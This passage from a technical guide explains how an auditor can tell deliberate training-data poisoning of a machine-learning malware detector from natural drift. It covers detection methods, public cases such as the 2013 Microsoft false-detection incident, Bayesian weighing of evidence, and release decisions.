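where x_i are the features, y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and x̃_i and ỹ_k are the rebuilt values. Suppose an example has the features 1, 0 and 1, and the network rebuilds them as 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8. It gives the correct class 0.7 and the wrong one 0.3. The error is then √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.09), or about 0.52.

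The detector averages the errors over batches of 25 to 100 examples and calculates their trend. A statistical test then checks whether the trend in one batch helps predict the trend in the next. If it doesn't, the detector signals drift.

Two additions protect the detector itself from planted data. The first limits how much extreme examples can change its weights during training. The second uses a built-in model of noise to switch off input features that appear corrupted.

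Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on 12 data streams of one million to 9.6 million examples. Six were artificial and six came from real sources, including particle physics, protein structure and laboratory sensors. Two contained network attacks, but none contained malware files. To simulate single planted instances, they gave 5% to 25% of the examples a random wrong label. To simulate planted concepts, they inserted 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. They compared the detector with five standard ones, using the same type of decision tree as the classifier throughout.

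The table gives their robustness scores for three of the real streams.

| Stream | Wrong labels: best standard detector | Wrong labels: robust detector | Planted concepts: best standard detector | Planted concepts: robust detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet attacks on connected devices | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Network intrusion | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Protein structure | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.60 |

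The robust detector came first on all 12 streams in both tests. It also came first when only 5% to 30% of the examples had labels, which is closer to a malware vendor's situation. Limiting the influence of extreme examples helped most against wrong labels, and switching off features helped most against planted concepts.

The scores are hard to interpret. Korycki and Krawczyk define relative loss of robustness at one level of poisoning as (M₀ − M_l) / M₀, where M₀ is performance on clean data and M_l is performance under attack. If accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.72, the loss is 0.20, so lower should be better. Yet they treat the highest scores in the table as the best. The scores make more sense as the share of performance the model keeps under attack.

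The formula that combines the levels doesn't match the published scores either. Its weights already add up to 1, but it still divides by the number of levels, so with five levels the result can't exceed 0.2. Nearly all the published scores are higher. The ranking is probably right, because it agrees with the reported accuracy, but the size of the differences is uncertain.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the cause of a change. Random wrong labels have no underlying pattern, so by Korycki and Krawczyk's distinction their first test is closer to noise than to an attack. It also doesn't resemble clean-label poisoning. The planted concepts are a better model of the payment apps, but all the published scores measure the classifier's performance. Nobody separately counted the detector's alarms for planted and natural concepts, which an auditor would need to know.

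In the payment example, the 500 apps make up 5% of a batch of 10,000, which fits the assumption that an attack is small. But real adoption of a payment library also starts small, so the detector might discount the first honest shops' apps. If an attacker sent more apps every month, the increase would look like natural drift.

### Relabelling or rejecting suspect files

KuafuDet, an early defence for Android malware detectors, tries to repair the training data. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2017), in *Automated poisoning attacks and defenses in malware detection systems*, assume that malware enters training with a benign label after an attacker gives it features of ordinary apps. They pick some of the apps furthest from the classifier's boundary on each side, assume that nobody has tampered with these, and compare the training apps with them. If an app labelled benign is similar enough to the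 selected malware, KuafuDet relabels it as malware and retrains the classifier.

They tested this with 16,000 training apps, 4,000 test apps and attackers of different strengths. The weakest attacker added random features, while the strongest knew the whole feature set and could manipulate almost all of it. The table shows the accuracy of one of their three classifiers, a support vector machine.

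| Attacker | Accuracy without the filter | Accuracy with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93.1% | 94.5% |
| Strong | 72.5% | 92.4% |
| Strongest | 64.3% | 89.3% |

Without an attack, the classifier's accuracy was 95.0%. The paper's claimed improvement of at least 15 points holds for all three classifiers only against the strongest attacker. The filter added about one point against the weak attacker.

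One of KuafuDet's similarity measures is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of features two apps share by the number that appear in either. The shop app has telephony, Wi-Fi and PayService, and the premium-SMS app has telephony, SEND_SMS and PayService. They share two features out of four, so the index is 0.5. If the cut-off were 0.4, KuafuDet would relabel the shop app as malware. In the payment example, this could add up to 500 wrong labels to the training data, whether real shops or an attacker made the apps. Chen, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the filter causes false positives, such as harmless apps that send text messages. They report no test of the filter under natural drift.

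A simpler filter, reject on negative impact (RONI), leaves a file out of training if adding it makes the classifier worse on a set of trusted files. *FortiNIDS*, a study of network intrusion detectors, applied RONI to a classifier made of many decision trees. Wrong labels had lowered its accuracy from 99.5% to 91.8%, and RONI raised it to 96.8%. Elsewhere, the study reports a much smaller loss from label poisoning, so these figures are only a rough guide.

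RONI can accept poisoned files and reject unpoisoned ones. The payment apps make version 8 worse only on premium-SMS malware with PayService, so RONI would accept them if its trusted set contained no such malware. It could also reject unpoisoned files from a changing software market, because they could lower accuracy on old trusted files.

### Training again without the suspect files

Counterfactual retraining lets an auditor who already suspects certain files test them directly, without a theory of what planted files look like. The auditor trains version 8 again without those files and changes nothing else. The result has to be compared with a version that uses the same labels. In the earlier example, corrected labels on old files had already lowered the weight of PayService from 0.40 to 0.35 before the new batch arrived, so without the 500 apps the weight should return to about 0.35.

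The vendor can remove files by month, upload account or source type. This table shows an invented result for version 8. The premium-SMS app's score is 0.9 plus the weight of PayService, and the threshold is 1.0.

| Files removed from training | Weight of PayService | Premium-SMS app's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| 500 randomly chosen benign apps | −0.09 | 0.81 |
| New files from customers' machines | −0.05 | 0.85 |
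| New files from public sharing platforms | 0.35 | 1.25 |

The second row is a control. Removing any 500 benign apps shrinks the training set and raises the share of malware in it, and the auditor has to know how much those changes matter. Here they hardly matter, which is good evidence that the files from sharing platforms are why version 8 misses the app. It isn't evidence that somebody planted those files, because honest developers' apps also end up on sharing platforms.

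The auditor could learn more if the weight stayed near −0.10 after they removed every file from a public platform. Files from customers' machines would then be enough to explain the change. Somebody might still have uploaded planted files, but version 8 would have missed the malware even without them. This assumes that the attacker couldn't also get files onto customers' machines.

### Random variation and cost

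Random choices in training can change verdicts by themselves, so retraining once without the suspect files may mislead. The auditor should train several models with those files and several without them, then compare the averages.

If the auditor trains n models with the batch and n without it, and the number of missed apps has a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the difference in average misses is s√(2/n). Suppose ten models trained with the batch miss an average of 55 of the 60 apps, ten without it miss an average of 8, and s is 5. The standard error is about 2.2, so chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 47. If the averages were 22 and 15 and s were 9, the standard error would be about 4, and a difference of 7 could easily be due to chance. Halving the standard error would take 40 models of each kind.

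An auditor who doesn't know which source to suspect needs many more training runs. With 40 sources, removing one at a time and training ten models for each case takes 410 runs, including the ten with nothing removed. At three hours per run, that is 51 days on one machine. The auditor could instead remove half the sources, see whether the behaviour disappears, and keep halving the group responsible, which takes about six rounds, or 60 runs. Measuring the influence of individual examples can take far more computation. Khaddaj and colleagues used 100,000 models to do it.

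The halving method works only if a single source is responsible. Suppose the 500 apps came from ten accounts with 50 apps each, and the weight of PayService falls in proportion to the number of apps. Removing one account would raise the weight only from −0.10 to about −0.06, so no account would look important. Removing any five accounts would raise it to about 0.13. Removing all new benign apps with PayService at once would be better, but that would remove the honest ones too.

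Real and planted apps can also hide each other's effects. Under the same assumption, about 280 apps are enough to push the premium-SMS app's score down to the threshold. If real shops made 300 of the apps and an attacker made 200, removing the attacker's apps would leave the score at 0.98, and the detector would still miss the malware. The auditor might conclude that the 200 apps did no harm, which would be correct for this app and this month even though the attacker had tried to cause harm.

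The retraining loop further complicates the comparison. If the vendor uses active learning, the suspect apps may have displaced other apps from the analysts' list. In the earlier example, payment apps took 120 of 400 places, so a faithful comparison would need labels for the 120 ordinary apps that came next on the list, about a day and a half of work for one analyst. If the vendor uses self-training, version 8 may already have labelled some malware as benign in the training data for version 9. Removing the original 500 apps from that data would leave those wrong labels in place.

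Warm starts cause a similar problem when the planted files arrived some time ago. If version 8 was trained starting from version 7, and the attack began six releases earlier, the auditor has to go back to the last version before the attack and repeat every update since. This is possible only if the vendor has kept the old files, labels and models.

### Tracing a failure back to training files

*Poison Forensics* (Shan et al., 2022) describes a method for cases where the auditor has a file that the detector got wrong but no suspect batch. The method groups the training examples by how they affect the model's parameters, then makes the model "unlearn" one group at a time, which approximates retraining without that group but takes less computation. If the error persists, the group probably didn't cause it, and the method sets it aside. The search continues within the remaining examples until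 only those responsible for the error are left.

The 60 missed apps would be a good starting point for version 8. This approach could save an auditor from testing every source. Because it looks for shared effects, it could also find planted files that came from many accounts. The auditor would still want to confirm the result by retraining from scratch without the identified files, because unlearning is only approximate.

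Tracing is harder when the vendor can't inspect all the training files, as would be the case if security companies trained a model together without showing each other their data. *UTrace* (2024) addresses poisoning forensics in this setting, called private collaborative learning.

In this kind of search, "innocent" means only that a group of files didn't contribute to the failure. If real shops had made the 500 payment apps, a successful search would still identify them, and a vendor who treated that result as proof of an attack would block honest developers.

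## How should an auditor weigh the evidence after a suspicious update?

The auditor of version 8 now has several test results, and either poisoning or drift could have produced most of them. Antivirus companies have faced the same problem with real files, and the few public cases give some idea of which evidence convinced the investigators.

### Public cases

MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry from 2020 called VirusTotal Poisoning. Researchers at the antivirus company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that many samples had arrived on a popular malware-sharing platform within a short time. The samples contained equivalent strings, shared between 74% and 98% of their code, and had the same compile time. The researchers discovered that somebody had used metame, a tool that automatically rewrites a program's code,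 to turn one file into many variants. Some variants didn't run but still counted as members of the family.

The discovery of metame showed that the surge was artificial. Criminals also mutate their code to escape detection, but the broken variants count against that explanation because they can't run and so can't encrypt anyone's files. The motive is still unknown. Somebody may have wanted to mislead detectors, or only to see whether they still recognised the altered code. The entry has no named culprit, no references, and no information about any detector that learned from the copies.

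A case at Microsoft is better documented. On 7 March 2013, its antivirus software flagged three harmless programs as malware, including a Brother printer installer. Jia and Batchelder (2013) report in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that the errors affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected them within eight hours. The day before the errors, somebody had fed the company's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of antivirus companies' detection patterns, and the systems produced detections that also matched ordinary software.

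The slides of the same talk, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013), list further clues. Nobody had seen the roughly 300 files in the wild, and they had reached VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from. About 2,000 junk files followed from late April. Batchelder and Jia also searched the previous three months for signs that somebody had already exploited a related weakness. They found six suspicious events but could draw no conclusion from them, even though they had just confirmed an attack and had Microsoft's records.

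In *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, Menn (2015) reported for Reuters that two former employees, speaking anonymously, accused Kaspersky Lab of running such a campaign for more than ten years. They said the company had doctored common software to look infected and sent it anonymously to VirusTotal so that Microsoft, AVG, Avast and others would flag the genuine versions. They also said co-founder Eugene Kaspersky ordered some of the attacks, partly to punish rivals he thought were copying his products. Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky Lab to the printer case.

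Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false" and said that it had also been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal. It acknowledged a one-time experiment in 2010 with 20 harmless files, which it later made public. Reuters describes that experiment as ten harmless files that Kaspersky reported to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 companies had declared them dangerous. The head of a Russian competitor, Dr.Web, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that his company had run a similar test with slightly modified clean files, but had not mislabelled any itself. He thought it unclear whether Kaspersky would have attacked rivals deliberately. The claim that companies copied verdicts is therefore well supported, but the alleged campaign rests on two anonymous witnesses.

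No confirmed later case of planted files changing a commercial malware detector appears to be public. MITRE ATLAS has other entries about malware detectors, such as Skylight Cyber's 2019 bypass of a Cylance product, but in that case researchers attacked a finished model. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show how an attacker could make antivirus engines label harmless Android apps as malicious, but this is also research, not an incident. The lack of published cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare, because a vendor may never notice a successful backdoor and has little reason to publicise one.

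The public cases also differ from the suspected attack on version 8. In the Microsoft case, automated systems were writing signatures, and the harm was false alarms on legitimate software. Nobody has publicly described criminals using clean-label files to get their own malware past a retrained classifier.

### What one alarm is worth

Because there are so few confirmed attacks, an auditor has to guess how often attacks happen. Suppose, using invented figures, that one update in 200 is poisoned, and that a test raises an alarm on 80% of poisoned updates and 30% of those with only natural drift. Among 20,000 updates, the test raises an alarm on 80 of the 100 poisoned ones and 5,970 of the other 19,900. The chance that an update with an alarm is poisoned is therefore 80 / 6,050, or 1.3%. If the test raises no alarm, the chance falls from 0.5% to about 0.14%.

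Odds make it easier to add more tests. The odds of poisoning start at 1 to 199. The alarm is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.67, times as likely under poisoning as under natural drift, so it multiplies the odds by 2.67. If a second, independent test also gives an alarm, and that alarm is twenty times as likely under poisoning, the odds become 2.67 × 20 / 199, or about 0.27 to 1. This is a probability of 21%, sixteen times the earlier figure, but natural drift is still much more likely.

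The two tests are independent if, among drifted updates, a false alarm from the first doesn't make one from the second more likely. In practice, they often aren't independent. A popular new packer could cause an alarm in Transcend, a long list of shared features in CADE, and a large change in the detector's weights, all in the same month. Suppose the second test flags 60% of poisoned updates and 3% of drifted ones. The table shows how much overlap between the tests' false alarms matters for the same 20,000 updates.

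| Relation between the two tests | Poisoned updates with both alarms | Drifted updates with both alarms | Chance of poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 48 | 179 | 21% |
| The second fires only when the first does | 60 | 597 | 9% |
| Their false alarms rarely coincide | 48 | 60 | 45% |

In the middle row, the first alarm adds nothing because it goes off whenever the second does, so an auditor who ran only the second test would also arrive at 9%. In the last row, only 1% of the drifted updates that set off the first test also set off the second. Two tests are therefore more useful together when their false alarms have different natural causes. For example, a drift detector and a check of upload records make a better pair than two drift detectors.

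Antivirus labels are a common example of correlated evidence. If 14 companies copied one company's verdict, as in Kaspersky's experiment, an auditor who counts their verdicts as 14 independent opinions will be far too confident in the label.

The starting odds matter as much as the tests. With the same two independent alarms, the probability that an update was poisoned is about 5% if one update in 1,000 is poisoned and 74% if one in 20 is. By October 2013, Batchelder and Jia were counting thousands of crafted files and suspect reports every month, so nearly every batch Microsoft collected then probably contained something planted. Most of it had no visible effect, so the useful base rate for an auditor is the share of odd updates that planted files caused, which is much harder to know.

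A vendor can estimate the 30% by replaying old updates, and the 80% by planting harmless test files in copies of old batches. The second estimate holds only for attacks similar to those the vendor simulated. Small false-alarm rates also take a long history to establish. If a test gave no false alarms in 100 past updates, its true rate could still be about 3%, and with only seven updates it could be as high as 35%. A vendor with a few months of history therefore can't support the claim that an alarm is twenty times as likely under poisoning as under drift.

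### The audit in order

The steps below start with evidence that could soon be lost and end with the work that takes the most effort. The auditor should also set the alarm thresholds before seeing any results for version 8. The ratings in the last column are judgements based on the evidence discussed so far, since nobody has tested these steps on a set of known attacks.

| Step | Result that favours poisoning | Result that favours natural change | Strength |
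|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Freeze the old version and reference data | A stored file no longer matches its recorded hash | None | Strong for tampering in the vendor's own store |
| 2. Run regression tests by family | One family lost, despite many training files from it | Losses in families that recent batches lacked | Weak |
| 3. Score the new batch | Many benign files with nearly identical odd scores | Odd scores across many kinds of file | Very weak |
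| 4. Inspect shared features | Unrelated programs share a component they never use, or many files don't run | The programs use a known product in the normal way | Moderate |
| 5. Check labels and submission patterns | A burst from new accounts, with no copies on customers' machines | Many established sources, and copies on customers' machines | Strongest available |
| 6. Retrain without the suspect batch | None | None | Strong on what caused the misses, silent on who made the files |

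The auditor should first freeze the evidence, because antivirus verdicts change and vendors delete files. The auditor needs versions 7 and 8, the training code, the files, and the labels as they stood at training time. The NSA guidance recommends keeping the history of the data in a signed ledger that accepts only additions, and storing a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the database fails its certificate check, the guidance says to abort training and audit the whole database. But a matching hash shows only that a file hasn't changed since the vendor stored it, so all 500 payment apps would pass regardless of who made them.

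The same guidance says not to store suspicious data. This is bad advice for an audit if taken literally, because deleting the files destroys the evidence. Storing them in an isolated archive that the training code can't read keeps any planted ones out of the model and lets analysts return to them later.

The reference data also need checking. Two of the crafted files from 2013 appeared in the August test set of AV-Test, an independent testing company. Batchelder and Jia explain that vendors send samples to aggregators, which pass them to testers, who trust the vendors. An auditor who builds a trusted set from shared feeds may therefore include files from the attack under investigation.

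The regression tests count the malware samples in each family that version 8 newly misses. The Microsoft case is a reason to run them on harmless programs too, grouped by publisher, since an attacker may want the detector to block a competitor's product. No set of harmless programs is complete. Dr.Web's head told KrebsOnSecurity that his company would never collect all the clean files in the world, and that this sometimes led to false alarms. The 60 misses are weak evidence by themselves, since the replay of past updates gave a p-value of 1/7.

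Scoring the batch with version 7 and the frozen calibration files mostly helps the auditor choose which files to open. A file with an ordinary score may still be poisoned.

When analysts open the files, they can start with the clues from the McAfee case. Identical strings and high code similarity are weak evidence by themselves, because any company that builds many apps from one template produces them. A shared compile time is slightly stronger, although some build tools write the same date into every program. Files that don't run are stronger still, since developers have little reason to release an app that can't open, but an analyst should first rule out damaged uploads. For the payment apps, the most useful test would be whether each app ever calls the library. A library that sits unused in 500 unrelated apps is suspicious, though developers sometimes leave unused code in place.

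Submission records are the only evidence in the table that the attacker didn't write into the files. In the Microsoft case, the files were new to everyone, came through Tor, and arrived a day before the bad detections. Each of these has innocent explanations. For example, security researchers also use Tor, and Microsoft found nothing when it looked at reports from customers who did, about one machine in 100,000. The combination is harder to explain. Timing relative to the vendor's schedule is another clue. The NSA guidance describes attackers who edit Wikipedia just before a known snapshot date, so that the snapshot is taken before anyone reverts the edits. Uploads that cluster just before the vendor's monthly cut-off would be suspicious for the same reason.

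Copies on customers' machines are the best evidence of natural change if the reports of them are genuine. Batchelder and Jia warn that an attacker can fake such reports. Microsoft responded by monitoring its telemetry for anomalies and by asking companies that share samples to attest to where they got them. An attacker can easily fake a few reports, but a convincing pattern of purchases, updates and crashes from thousands of phones would be much harder to fake.

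An analyst should check the labels independently, ideally on a random sample, and the auditor should find out which antivirus product flagged a file first and which ones followed. If a wrong label spread from one product to the others, their agreement is not evidence that the label is correct.

Counterfactual retraining comes last because it takes a lot of compute and needs a suspect group, which the earlier steps supply. If version 8 still misses the 60 apps when retrained without the 500 payment apps, the auditor should look at corrected labels, forgetting, or other sources. If it detects them again, that result doesn't change the odds, estimated from submission records and analysts' judgments, that the payment apps came from an attacker rather than real shops.

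An auditor might combine the steps for version 8 like this, again with invented strengths. The family loss, the odd scores and the shared component all come from the same 500 apps, so they count once, with a factor of 2.7. The apps arrived over two days from accounts opened that week, and none has appeared on a customer's phone. If this pattern is twenty times as likely under poisoning, the probability of poisoning rises to 21%. If many of the apps also crash on opening, and this is ten times as likely under poisoning even given the upload pattern, the probability rises to about 73%. If the apps had instead appeared on thousands of customers' phones, and this were twenty times as likely with real shops, the probability would have dropped to about 0.07%.

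### Which files to open first

Analysts can't open every file. At 80 files a day, one analyst would need a week to examine the 500 payment apps and the 60 missed ones. Forensic investigators have the same problem with seized computers, so they use triage, quickly ranking the files to decide which to examine fully.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* proposes ranking Windows files by a detector's probability that each is malware, highest first. The probabilities are adjusted to match how often such files really are malicious. The method also uses two flags, neither of which changes a file's rank. One marks files whose verdict has too little support, as in Transcend, and these files go to manual review or reassessment. The other marks weeks whose files differ from a fixed reference period, which leads to reassessment of the model.

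An audit should keep the same separation, assessing how dangerous a file is, how far the detector can be trusted on it, and whether somebody planted it. One combined score would hide which of these caused an alarm. But the framework's ranking by probability of malware would suit an audit badly, because the 500 payment apps are harmless and would go to the bottom of the queue. A random sample from each upload source is better. If 10% of the apps don't run, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that doesn't, and takes less than half a day.

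The study is a planned evaluation with no results yet. It also excludes manipulation by an attacker, so it can't show how the flags would respond to planted files. One useful part of the plan compares how many weeks drift alarms and a simple check for a drop in accuracy take to react, with both set to the same false alarm rate. Otherwise, a detector could look fast just by raising alarms constantly.

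The main test data contain 45,000 files a week, half of them malware. To check the effect of the base rate, the plan also calls for repeating the evaluation with less malware, including a mix of about one malicious file to 55 benign ones. Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of benign files. With equal numbers of malicious and benign files, 99% of its alarms are correct, but with one malicious file to 55 benign, only 63% are. An auditor who reads results from a balanced test should expect a similar fall in the share of correct alarms when malware is rare, and a much steeper one when the event being detected is as rare as a poisoned update.

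### Deciding under doubt

The vendor usually has to act before the probability gets near 0 or 100%. The decision to release depends on both the probability and the harm each mistake would do.

Suppose that, over the next month, releasing version 8 would expose 1,000 customers to the missed malware if an attacker planted the apps, and 100 if real shops made them. The first figure is higher because an attacker would exploit the gap. Holding back the 500 apps would do no harm if they were planted. If they were real, the detector would wrongly block shop apps that send order confirmations by text message, affecting 300 customers. Let p be the probability of poisoning, and count each affected customer equally. Holding back is better when

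300(1 − p) < 1,000p + 100(1 − p),

which means when p is above about 17%. With a single alarm, at 1.3%, the vendor should release. With two independent alarms, at 21%, it should hold the apps back. If the second test fired only when the first did, the probability would be 9% and the vendor should release after all, so a mistaken assumption of independence would reverse the decision.

The decision also depends on how bad an infection is relative to a blocked shop app. If one infection is as bad as three blocked apps, holding back is better at any probability of poisoning above zero, because the 100 infections expected with real shops already balance the 300 blocked apps. The vendor then doesn't need to know who made the files.

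Holding back a batch does the least harm when the suspect group is narrow. Version 8 can still learn from the month's other files, and the vendor can add the held apps in a later cycle if copies appear on customers' phones. Holding back does more harm when the suspect files are malware from a new family. For example, a vendor that held back the Android family Dnotua when it first appeared would have kept missing it. The vendor should therefore set a review date for every held batch. Otherwise, an attacker could keep genuine new files out of training by making them look suspicious.

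The vendor can also release version 8 and keep version 7 running beside it. In the earlier regression-test example, version 8 caught 8,433 of 10,000 malicious files. A rule that blocks a file if either version flags it would catch 8,750, because version 7 caught 317 that version 8 missed. The rule would also keep version 7's false alarms, including those on real shops that version 8 had learned to avoid. When the change is natural, these false alarms and the extra computation are the main drawbacks.

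An "either" rule would make things worse if the attacker wanted false alarms, as in the printer case, because one poisoned version would be enough to block a harmless program. In that case, the vendor should block a file only if both versions flag it. The vendor could also send disagreements to analysts, but the two versions disagree on 667 of the malicious files in the example, and reviewing those alone would take more than eight days. None of these rules helps against a backdoor that version 7 already had.

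Rolling back to version 7 is the fastest response when customers are already suffering harm. In the same example, it would restore detection of 317 malicious files and lose detection of 350, a small net loss in the first month. The loss grows if the vendor then stops updating, because malware keeps changing. A rollback also leaves the 500 apps in the archive, so the next retraining would bring the problem back unless the vendor isolates them first.

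Microsoft could correct the three wrong detections one by one because each signature is a separate rule. A neural network doesn't store its knowledge in separate rules, so the vendor can't simply delete what the network learned from the planted files. But the vendor can keep version 8 and add a signature for the 60 missed apps. This would catch exact copies immediately and do very little harm if the change was natural, though new variants of the family might still get through.

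None of these responses requires identifying the attacker. In 2013, Batchelder told his staff not to look for the culprit because he wanted to fix the underlying weakness, which was that the industry's systems relied on trust. AVG's former technology chief told Reuters that large numbers of bad samples had arrived in waves for about four years and stopped after the company built filters and improved its detection engine. The last wave came at the beginning of 2013, so the sender may simply have given up, but the filters would have been worth having either way.
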